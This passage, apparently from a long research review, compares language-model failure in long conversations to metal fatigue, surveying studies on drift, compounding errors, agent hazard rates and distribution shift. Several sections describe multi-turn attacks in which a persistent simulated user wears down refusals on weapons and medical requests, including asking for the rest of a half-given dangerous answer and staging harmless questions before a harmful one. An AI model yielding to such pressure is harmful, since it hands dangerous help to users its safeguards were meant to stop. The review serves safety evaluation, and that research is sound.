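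The balanced turns make this conclusion doubtful. On the same code items, 50 balanced turns with no one-sided block gave scores of −0.30 for one model and −0.45 for the other, an average of about −0.38. The balanced turns alone could therefore account for the whole shift. If they do, moving the five one-sided turns would make no difference here, even if their position matters a lot in other conversations.

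A further test replaced the filler with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France. The score fell to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano, too small to distinguish from zero, and to −0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. So the content of the earlier turns mattered more than their number. The trivia was probably shorter than the code, though, so the two histories also differed in length.

Temkit also had three models judge 21 items in a single conversation, so that their own answers built up in the context. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7 to 100 per cent by position 14. Because the items were getting worse, a judge who forgot each one immediately would have produced much the same pattern. Temkit attributes the rise to the models' growing history of answers, but when it mixed good and bad items, the answers showed no trend with position.

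### Drift that settles at a level

Engineers have no reason to expect fatigue damage to stop growing while the load continues, but an effect that passes through text may reach a limit. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue in *Drift No More?* (2025) that drift in conversations does reach one. They compared each tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, that received the same conversation. At each turn *t* they calculated *D*ₜ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token. *D*ₜ is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

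Their model of how the divergence changes is

*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

Here *g* is the systematic change in divergence at its current level, *η*ₜ is random variation and *δ*ₜ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the original goal. Divergence settles where the expected change is zero. If *g* is linear, *g*(*D*) = *a* + *bD* with *b* between −1 and 0, then without reminders it settles at *D*\* = −*a*/*b*.

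Suppose *a* is 3 and *b* is −0.3. If the divergence starts at zero and we ignore random variation, it rises to 3, then 5.1, then about 6.6, and approaches 10. A correction that subtracts 1 at every turn would lower that limit to about 6.7. If *b* were zero, nothing would pull the divergence back, and it would rise by 3 at every turn, reaching 30 after ten. Miner's rule resembles this last case because the damage from each cycle stays in the sum in full.

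Dongre and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, models rewrote a passage over eight turns as three formal bullet points of fixed length, while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. In the other, the tested models played the customer in a customer-service simulation. The divergence did not rise steadily in either task. In the customer-service task, two reminders of the customer's goal lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent, and the scores that another model gave for staying in role and on task rose by 16 to 27 per cent.

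The evidence that something pulls the models back is weaker. Without reminders, the fitted values of *b* in the rewriting task were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43, but random variation alone would produce a value of −1. If each turn's divergence were drawn independently around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one even with nothing pulling it back. With reminders, the fitted value for Llama-3.1-8B was −2.44, which in the equation would make the divergence swing more widely at each turn instead of settling.

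Eight turns also give only seven turn-to-turn changes. With reminders, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70-billion-weight version. The experiments are good evidence that drift need not grow from turn to turn in short conversations, but not about what happens by turn 100. Even a steady level doesn't guarantee safety, because a model can be consistently wrong.

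### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated self-conditioning from the effect of length. Each model had a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

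The researchers then replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error did not count against the model again. Serval's corrupted counter, which kept adding one to a false number, would have scored as correct under this rule.

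In the smaller models, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even after a history with no errors, which suggests that length has an effect. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more wrong answers. Increasing model size largely removed the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose.

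Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in its context, and keeping fewer turns worked better. Trimming suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. In other conversations, trimming can remove information the model still needs, such as an allergy the user mentioned at turn 3. Asking the models to recheck their earlier totals was less successful. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy then collapsed sooner.

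Qwen3 models that reason in hidden text before answering did not show self-conditioning on this task. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons without choosing between them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have made these models less inclined to continue a pattern in their context. Or it may have helped that the experiment removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked through each new turn afresh.

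Reasoning does not protect models from every kind of earlier error. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check these drafts before solving the problem. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

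| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 | 88 | 86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65 | 41 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52 | 18 | 21 |

A second wrong draft lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy again but did not lower GPT-OSS-20B's any further, so whether the harm grew with exposure depended on the model even within one task. Telling the models explicitly that the draft was wrong did not generally restore the lost accuracy. On a number puzzle, solutions written with the wrong draft in context were also closer to it in structure than solutions written without it.

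The two experiments differ in how easily the old errors can mislead the model. In the running-total task, each turn brings a new word, and the model can do the new addition without copying anything from earlier turns. A wrong draft is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve, so the model can reject its answer but still borrow its method. This may explain why reasoning helps in one case and not in the other, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of error in the same models.

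*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found clearer growth with exposure. The study put the same wrong answer into the conversation several times, as if the assistant had given it repeatedly and the user had never objected. As the repetitions increased from one to five, performance fell almost continuously, by at least a further 14 per cent. This part of the study used three small models. The two results are compatible, because Temkit left out almost exactly this range of repetitions, and an effect could grow over the first few turns and then stop growing.

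Mistakes of this kind also appear in longer agent runs. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20, 48 and 33 per cent of the failures resembled self-conditioning. In one failed run, an agent searching an online shop kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step was wrong.

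### Safety under a persistent user

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, by Parisa Salmani and Peter Lewis, makes the strongest case that effects grow with exposure. Salmani and Lewis gave three open-weight models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, labelled every reply.

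Depth in this study is the number of messages from both speakers after the first request, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. For the shorter conversations, Salmani and Lewis generated two candidate messages at every turn and followed every branch to depth 11, which gave 2,048 paths in each tree. For the longer ones, they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations for each combination of model and request. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

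| Model and request | Depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

In every row, the share of safe replies falls from depth 1 to depth 11 and again from depth 11 to depth 101, which is hard to reconcile with an effect that is complete by the fifth turn. But the decline slows sharply. The average drop is about 47 percentage points over the five replies from depth 1 to depth 11, or roughly 9 points per reply, and about 19 points over the next 45 replies, or roughly 0.4 points per reply. The comparison is approximate because the figures for depth 11 and depth 101 come from different sampling methods.

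Salmani and Lewis do not claim that the number of turns caused the decline. As a conversation continued, the amount of text, the number of messages from a persistent user and the number of the model's own replies all increased together. The percentages also include conversations that had already gone wrong, so they do not separate first failures from continuing failures.

After about depth 30 to 40, the assistant's replies kept getting less safe, even though the classifier labelled at least half of the simulated user's messages safe for much of the remaining conversation. If the model had responded only to the harmfulness of the latest message, its replies should have become safer again. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and partial concessions, still in the context, may have made later compliance more likely. They add that a message that looks harmless may still serve the harmful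 goal. For example, a user who has already received half of a dangerous answer can ask for the rest by writing "go on".

The study covers three models, two requests and one classifier. Other judges might disagree about partial refusals or medical information, and the hostile conversation around a reply may have affected how the classifier labeled it. Two requests are too few to show how common the decline is across harmful requests. It is also unclear how closely a simulated user who never gives up resembles real users.

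### Why some effects level off and others continue

These experiments differ partly in whether the pressure adapts to the model's replies. Temkit fixed the earlier questions and answers in advance, and they concerned other pieces of code or other meals. The simulated user in the safety study wrote each message after the model's latest reply and pursued one goal throughout. Someone who tries fifty different arguments is more likely to find one that works than someone who repeats the same argument fifty times, even if no argument makes the model more vulnerable to the next. Safety could then keep declining for a long time, at a slowing rate, even if the effect of a given message never grew.

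Feedback is another difference. Temkit's main experiment kept the model's new answers out of the history, whereas an unsafe reply in the safety study stayed in the context and could affect everything after it. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) describe this sort of persistence with a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They measured how consistently models stayed in the same state across three model families and six datasets, and found that this persistence was closely related to how similar the models' internal states were from one turn to the next.

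A Markov chain can produce a decline in safety that levels off by itself. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of an unsafe reply after a safe one and an 80 per cent chance after an unsafe one. The share of unsafe replies is 5 per cent at the first turn, about 9 per cent at the second and 19 per cent by the tenth. It never passes 20 per cent, because at that level as many conversations would switch from unsafe to safe replies as from safe to unsafe. If the chance of an unsafe reply depended on the number of earlier unsafe replies instead of only the last reply, the share could keep rising well beyond 20 per cent.

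A third explanation treats the context as evidence about what kind of text the model should produce. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that the effect of examples in a prompt follows an S-shaped curve, with each further example adding less evidence than the one before. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives a version with an explicit floor and ceiling:

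*p*(*N*) = *p*₀ + (*q* − *p*₀) · *σ*(*b* + *γN*^(1−*α*))

Here *N* is the length of the context, *p*₀ is the starting level and *q* is the ceiling. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. A negative *b* represents the model's initial scepticism, *γ* is the strength of the evidence, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the rate at which further evidence loses value. The model shifts from scepticism to commitment at *N*\* = (−*b*/*γ*)^(1/(1−*α*)).

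As an invented example, let *b* be −4, *γ* be 1 and *α* be 0.5, where *N* is the number of examples. The tipping point is then 16 examples. The model is 12 per cent of the way from floor to ceiling after 4 examples, 50 per cent after 16, 88 per cent after 36 and 98 per cent after 64. Researchers testing this same model would therefore find a steep rise between 4 and 36 examples but almost none between 64 and 100.

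The results of Nam and colleagues could therefore come from the steep part of such a curve, and Temkit's from the flat part at the top. Temkit rejects gradual updating because the shift does not grow after five turns, but the data include no shorter histories, so gradual updating could have finished before then. The curve could also explain the long decline in the safety study if conversations had different tipping points, since each could change quickly while the average fell slowly. However, both papers on the curve studied how models learn from examples, and it is unknown whether the curve also describes refusals.

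The safety study does not separate these explanations, or the mechanisms Salmani and Lewis mention, which are uneven attention to different parts of a long text and a tendency to accommodate the user. The method Sinha and colleagues used on running totals would separate at least some of them. A researcher could take a conversation in which the model's replies became unsafe, keep the user's messages, replace every unsafe reply with a refusal and sample the next reply. If the model became safe again, its own earlier replies caused much of the decline. If it did not, the cause would more likely be the user's messages or the length of the text. The edited conversation would be slightly unnatural, because the user would sometimes answer a concession the assistant no longer makes.

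## Whether the risk of failure rises with every turn

The falling percentages in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* are rates per turn, but the comparison with metal concerns first failures. An axle near the end of its life is more likely to break in the next thousand cycles than a new axle under the same load. If conversations wore a model out, a conversation that had stayed safe for 99 turns would be more likely to fail at the next turn than one that had just begun.

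### Survival and hazard

The hazard *h*(*t*) is the probability of a first failure at turn *t*, given that none has occurred before it. Survival, *S*(*t*), is the probability that a conversation gets through turn *t* without any failure. To do so it has to get through every turn up to then, so

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

As long as there is some risk of failure at each turn, a smaller share of conversations survives to each later turn, even if the hazard never changes. At a constant hazard of 2 per cent, 82 per cent of conversations survive 10 turns and 36 per cent survive 50. A conversation that has survived 49 turns has the same 2 per cent chance of failing at the next one as a new conversation has at its first, so these figures don't show a model in decline, although a graph of them looks that way. Under Miner's rule, by contrast, a part that used up 2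 per cent of its life in each cycle would break at the fiftieth.

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, gives bounds on the chance of at least one failure in a conversation. If the hazard is at least *p* at every turn, that chance over *T* turns is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. It is never more than the sum of the risks at each turn. For a constant, independent risk of 2 per cent over 50 turns, the first formula gives 64 per cent and the sum gives 100 per cent. The sum resembles Miner's rule, but it is only an upper bound, and 36 per cent of these conversations would have no failure in 50 turns.

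An agent can be certain to fail eventually even if its hazard, the chance of failing on the next turn, never rises. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) considers agents that must obey a safety rule throughout a run. If the hazard stays above some fixed minimum greater than zero, an agent that keeps going will almost surely break the rule eventually. The paper does not assume that the hazard always rises as a run gets longer.

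It also counts safety-critical opportunities, the moments when an agent could break the rule, instead of turns. An agent told not to delete files, for example, runs no risk of deleting one while it reads a manual. Suppose the risk is 2 per cent at every opportunity, and opportunities come once in ten turns early in a run but every second turn near its end. The risk per turn then rises from 0.2 to 1 per cent, although the risk at each opportunity has not changed.

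### Unsafe replies and first failures

The rate of unsafe replies at each turn can move very differently from the hazard, which counts only conversations that were still safe before that turn. In *TAF-MED* (2026), eight models took part in 4,000 three-turn conversations about medical treatment that the user intended to carry out alone. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4 per cent at the first turn, 63.0 per cent at the second and 53.1 per cent at the third. If the last figure were a hazard, more than half of the conversations still safe after two turns would have failed at the third.

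The study's totals show that the risk of failure did not rise with every turn. At the first turn 1,054 conversations failed, and at the second 2,521 replies were unsafe, so at least 1,467 conversations must have failed for the first time at the second turn. Since 2,864 conversations failed at some point, at most 343 could have first failed at the third. Among conversations that had not yet failed, the risk was therefore 26 per cent at the first turn, at least 50 per cent at the second and at most 23 per cent at the third. Most of the unsafe replies at the third turn came from conversations that had already failed.

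The failure rate may have fallen at the third turn because the third message was easier to answer safely, or because the mix of models had changed. Among conversations that were safe at the first turn, the share that later failed ranged from 24.4 per cent for Grok 4.3 to 96.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Few of the conversations that were still safe by the third turn would have involved the models that failed more often.

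### How mixtures hide the risk in a single conversation

Suppose half of all conversations have a hazard of 0.5 per cent at every turn and the other half 5 per cent. The difference could come from the topic, the user or the model. At turn 1 the observed hazard is the average of the two, 2.75 per cent. Out of 500 conversations of each kind, about 391 of the safer ones and 41 of the riskier ones survive the first 49 turns. The observed hazard at turn 50 is about 0.9 per cent, two-thirds lower than at turn 1, even though the risk within each conversation has stayed the same.

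In a mixture of conversations with different risks, the observed hazard can fall even while the risk in each conversation rises. If each conversation's risk grew by 1 per cent of its current value at every turn, it would be 63 per cent higher by turn 50. The observed hazard would still fall from 2.75 to about 1.2 per cent, because most of the riskier conversations would have failed by then. Similarly, axles with bad manufacturing flaws break first, so a fleet's failure rate can drop for a while even as cracks grow in every remaining axle.

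Pooling conversations with different constant risks can make the observed hazard fall over time but cannot make it rise. A falling hazard in pooled data is therefore weak evidence about any single conversation, while a rising one is more informative.

### The dispute over agents

Researchers have argued about how the risk of failure changes during a task, mainly using data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and related fields, estimates how long each task takes a person, and plots the agents' success rate against that time. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it would succeed half the time.

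In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is a half-life like a radioactive isotope's. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. This would happen if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one meant failing the whole task.

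If the hazard is constant, the 80 per cent horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon. Ord checked this against METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data. Its 80 per cent horizon was 15 minutes and its 50 per cent horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His exponential curve fitted roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. He offered the constant hazard as an approximation and a baseline.

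Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton had fitted the data with a Weibull distribution:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the time scale. The hazard falls over time if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Ord compares a rising hazard to ageing. The distribution is named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull, who used it in 1951 to describe the fatigue life of steel, among other things.

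Hamilton's estimates of *k* were all below 1, clustering around 0.6 for models and about 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. An agent would succeed at 35 per cent of tasks twice as long as its 50 per cent horizon, compared with 25 per cent if the hazard were constant. An extra adjustable number always improves a fit, but Ord was convinced because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. He concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on, whereas wear would make it rise.

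However, METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, and the two disagreed by a factor of about 20 on the length of task an agent would complete 99 per cent of the time. Ord had also described another explanation for the declining hazard in a footnote to his 2025 paper. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging over them makes the hazard appear to decline even when it is constant within each task. METR's curve is open to this problem because its two-hour tasks are not continuations of its one-hour tasks.

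### What repeated runs can show

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curve cannot settle the question. Zhao's model gives each task its own difficulty, *Z*, so that the chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

If *Z* can vary between tasks in any way, a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with every true *k* from 0.6 upwards, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. METR's type of curve sets a similar lower limit on *k* and no upper limit. Data from more tasks would not determine *k*, because different values of *k* can produce exactly the same curve.

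Running each task more than once does help. If the runs are independent, the chance that two of them both succeed is *p*² = exp(−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*). This equals the chance that a single run succeeds at an equally difficult task of length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*. With a constant hazard, two successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a two-hour task. With a rising hazard, they are more likely, because the second hour of the two-hour task is riskier than the first. If *k* is 2, for example, two successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at an 85-minute task. Zhao therefore estimates 1/*k* from how often both runs of a task succeed. A value above 1 indicates a falling hazard and a value below 1 a rising one.

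Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data, which contain 170 and 228 tasks and have 155 in common. No model had a 95 per cent interval for 1/*k* entirely above 1. The repeated runs therefore neither support nor exclude the declining hazard that Ord inferred.

For the strongest models, the estimates suggest a rising hazard. In the older release, all five models with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 100 minutes had intervals entirely below 1. The estimate for GPT-5 was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54), which corresponds to a *k* of about 3. These figures compare only runs that started in separate batches. Runs launched together might share a fault, such as a broken server, which would make their results agree more often and look like evidence of a rising hazard.

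The newer release gives a weaker result. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs in separate batches, and three of those had intervals below 1. When Zhao left out tasks with estimated human times and kept only those on which METR had timed people, none of the ten models had an interval entirely below 1, even with every pair of runs included.

Zhao also cites an analysis of the same data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who compared the 50 per cent horizon for a single success with the horizon for four successes in four runs. The second horizon was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter, whereas a constant hazard in Zhao's model would make it four times shorter. This result points in the same direction, but because it uses the same data, it is not independent support.

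A *k* above 1 would describe what happens during a task only if a one-hour task behaved like the first hour of a two-hour task. METR's data cannot be used to test this, because no task in them appears at two lengths. A *k* above 1 could also arise because the difficulty of tasks grows faster than the time people need for them. A two-hour programming task may require an idea that no one-hour task requires, and an agent that lacks the idea will fail no matter how few turns it has taken. Zhao says the data fit both explanations, and that deciding between them would require repeated runs of the same task, cut off at several lengths.

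Zhao also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and does not correct for the many intervals tested. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, and Zhao reports having checked the proofs and results personally. The argument from *p* to *p*² is short enough for a reader to check by hand. The estimates for particular models depend on more assumptions, and they measure time in human minutes rather than turns or tokens.

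### Runs followed to the first failure

In conversations, researchers can record the turn of each first failure instead of inferring the hazard from tasks of different lengths. *One Battle After Another* (2025) followed sessions in which a simulated user kept adding and changing instructions for up to 50 turns. The three best models had failed half of their sessions by about turn 15, and the others by about turn 10. Constant hazards of roughly 4.5 and 7 per cent per turn would give the same halfway points.

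However, the losses were steepest at turns 4 to 5 and again at turns 11 to 12. The paper attributes this to a limit on how many interleaved topics and instructions a model can track. The test's rules may have contributed to the earlier drop, because a session ended only when the simulated user ran out of patience. Neither a constant hazard nor steady wear would produce two separate drops.

The shape also varies from one model to another. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave eight models a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the model could wait or take the smaller reward, which ended the run. Of 84,540 runs, 14,025 ended this way. The hazard was nearly flat for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. It peaked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and both early and late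 for Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small, though only the late peaks resemble wear.

In the pooled data, 6.2 per cent of runs ended at the first step, and the paper describes the later steps as a low-risk tail. Pooling runs with very different levels of risk could produce this pattern. For example, telling the model to act as a child multiplied the odds of taking the reward at a given step by 8.65, compared with telling it to act as an adult. The paper also puts the median failure at about step 17, which is hard to reconcile with an early peak and a low-risk tail. The results for individual models are therefore a better guide than the pooled figures.

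Bogdanov and colleagues sorted the reasons models gave for giving up into seven categories. One category, which covered exhaustion, boredom and accumulated effort, accounted for 10.6 per cent of all classified failures and 19.7 per cent of those in the last six steps. Bogdanov and colleagues think the shift towards such language most likely comes from models having learned how people describe self-control, and not from any resource running out. The prompt also included the current step number, which showed how long the model had waited.

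### Whether accumulated drift protects a conversation

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, analysed the hazard in 36,951 turns with nine models. Each conversation started with a question the model answered correctly, followed by up to eight messages meant to change its answer. The first wrong answer counted as the failure. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the distance between one message and the next. A large distance is an abrupt shift, and the sum of the distances so far is the cumulative drift.

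Abrupt shifts raised the hazard of failure sharply, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Cumulative drift appeared to lower the risk, and in a second type of statistical model it was associated with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt in conversations that survive several shifts. If so, earlier turns would make a conversation less likely to fail, unlike load cycles, which weaken an axle.

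The shifts were mostly changes of tactic, since the user never leaves the original question. The data come from a benchmark that Li, Miao and colleagues built from multiple-choice questions and eight stock messages (*Firm or Fickle?*, 2025), including "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim to be an expert, and a pretence of agreeing with an answer the model never gave. An abrupt shift may therefore raise the hazard because of the message it leads to rather than the abruptness itself. The hazard analysis did not include message type as a separate factor.

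The apparent protection could come from survivor selection, the same process that lowers the hazard in a mixture. For example, two groups might each start with 100 fragile and 100 sturdy conversations. In one group the user makes an abrupt shift, and 50 per cent of the fragile conversations and 5 per cent of the sturdy ones fail. In the other group there is no shift, and 10 per cent of the fragile conversations and 1 per cent of the sturdy ones fail. At the next turn, the risk is 10 per cent for each surviving fragile conversation and 1 per cent for each surviving sturdy one, in both groups. The hazard is then about 4.1 per cent in the group that had the shift and 5.3 per cent in the other. The first group has the lower hazard because fewer of its fragile conversations are left, even though the shift made no conversation safer.

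Some conversations in the benchmark are probably more prone to failure than others. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and it probably abandons a lucky guess sooner than an answer it gave with high confidence. The analysis controls for subject, question difficulty and model, but not for the model's confidence in its first answer.

Li and colleagues argue that the protection is not a statistical artefact because it appears in both types of statistical model. But the second type predicts the time of failure from summaries of each conversation's drift, and cumulative drift can only grow. If the summaries stop at the failure, a conversation that lasts eight turns will usually have more cumulative drift than one that fails at the second turn, because it lasted longer. In that case, the protection could still be a result of selection even though the two models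 agree. The paper also reports the opposite of protection when it describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds against at least 7.8 for the low-risk group.

Selection is therefore enough to explain the finding, although models may also adapt. Researchers could test for adaptation by giving a model every question with the same scripted series of correct answers, under varied pressure in one version and repeated pressure in the other. They would then sample its reply to the same final message. No conversation could drop out before the measurement, so any remaining difference between the versions would have to come from the history.

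One result in the study is weak evidence of a rising hazard. Li and colleagues tested a warning system on 140 conversations, of which 88 failed, at round 5.7 on average. If the hazard were constant and the same share failed within eight rounds, the average would be about 3.9, and a mixture of constant hazards would make it earlier still. On these figures, some conversations became riskier as they went on. The sample may not be typical, because the study set aside a fifth of its data for testing, which should have been several times as many conversations.

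### What a rising hazard would show

A fatigue test applies the same load at every cycle, so if the risk of failure rises, the part must have changed. In a conversation with a stateless language model, the input changes at every turn, and the risk can rise within a single conversation only through its context.

Later turns may be harder, as they were in Serval's bookkeeping task. The context may have grown so long that the model overlooks an instruction near the beginning. The context may also contain earlier mistakes or concessions that the model continues. In the benchmark of stock messages, the user's objections accumulate too, and the model may treat eight of them as stronger evidence of a wrong answer than one.

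A user's plan can have the same effect. Someone might ask ordinary chemistry questions for 39 turns and make the first dangerous request at turn 40. The hazard would be close to zero until then and jump, even if the model were just as likely to grant that request at the start of a new conversation. If the model grants it more often at turn 40 than in a new conversation, the earlier questions have raised the risk, perhaps by making the request look like coursework.

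## Long conversations as unusual inputs

If a model complies with a dangerous request at turn 40 that it would refuse in a new chat, the cause must lie in the preceding 39 turns. Late failures may occur because long contexts differ from those used in the model's safety training. If so, the model was already unreliable on such inputs when the developer released it, and a long conversation is one way for a user to produce them.

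### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. A program trained on daytime photographs to recognise pedestrians may miss them at night, even though the program itself has not changed.

For a language model, let *u*(*c*) be the probability of an unsafe reply to context *c*, and let *P*(*c*) be how often that context occurs. The overall rate of unsafe replies, summed over all contexts, is

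*R* = Σ *P*(*c*) *u*(*c*)

Training lowers *u*(*c*) mainly for contexts that are common in the training data, because they have the most weight in the average that training improves. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 1 per cent of short contexts and 30 per cent of long ones. The overall rate is about 1.3 per cent if one context in a hundred is long, and 6.8 per cent if one in five is long, even though *u*(*c*) has not changed for any context.

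A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, some as long as books. It then learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests from a much smaller set of examples. A long context can therefore be familiar from the first stage of training but not from the second. According to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, most safety training uses short, single-prompt examples of harmful requests, with feedback on isolated replies. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses the term "static-to-dynamic generalization gap" for the possibility that behaviour learned from single prompts fails to carry over to conversations.

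A context can be unusual in its length, content or arrangement. Length includes the distance between pieces of text, such as 80,000 tokens between a rule and the request it covers. Even a short prompt can have unusual content, such as random words. Arrangement is the order of instructions and replies, and who wrote them. For example, an assistant may already have explained how locks work when the user asks how to open a neighbour's door. A safety example with only one prompt cannot contain that arrangement. By turn 100, a real conversation may be unusual in all three respects, so researchers build artificial contexts to study them separately.

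### How the predictions differ from those of fatigue

If length alone makes a context unusual, harmless filler should change a model's behaviour. Under the fatigue analogy, filler should do almost nothing, because a page from an encyclopedia does not push against the model's training, so it would count as a load below the fatigue limit.

A model's behavior could also change in either direction during a long conversation. Training does little to determine how a model responds to unfamiliar inputs, so one model might refuse less often and another more often. Accumulated damage, by contrast, should only make a model less safe.

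An unusual context should cause failures even when the model receives it in the first call, with no earlier conversation. Any explanation based on the context predicts this, so such failures would count against wear without showing which of those explanations is right.

Finally, training on the unusual contexts should help. If length is the problem, long examples should help more than short ones that teach the same lesson.

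### Padding an agent's task

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks for AI agents. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents will carry out harmful jobs, such as fraud, using simulated tools. They also ran harmless tasks. They chose the easiest versions, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about the first tool, so that failures would more likely come from the padding than from the task's difficulty.

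The experiments used four kinds of padding: random tokens, fiction, factual text related to the category of harm, and descriptions of other tasks that the agent should ignore. The padding came either before or after the real task. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent | Fell from about 80 to about 40 per cent |
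| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80 per cent | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fairly stable, then rose near its length limit | Fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested |

Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10 per cent with 200,000 tokens of padding, while the body reports that the rate halved, which would make it about 40 per cent.

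Refusals therefore rose in one model and fell in another, which is consistent with distribution shift but not with wear. But these changes are a poor measure of safety. Grok 4 Fast refused fewer harmful tasks but also lost the ability to complete any task, so it did not become more dangerous in practice. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may not reflect caution, since Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. An agent may decline a task because 200,000 random tokens have made the instructions hard to follow.

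The kind of padding also affected GPT-4.1-nano's scores on harmful tasks, which were higher with fiction or factual text than with random tokens, and lowest with descriptions of other tasks. In both models for which the paper compares padding positions, performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. The researchers suggest that attention works less well across distances that are rare in training, but they could not inspect the models to check. They tested only four models, all through commercial services that may add their own safety filters. They also used GPT-4.1-nano to judge refusals by three of the models, including itself.

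### Length without distracting content

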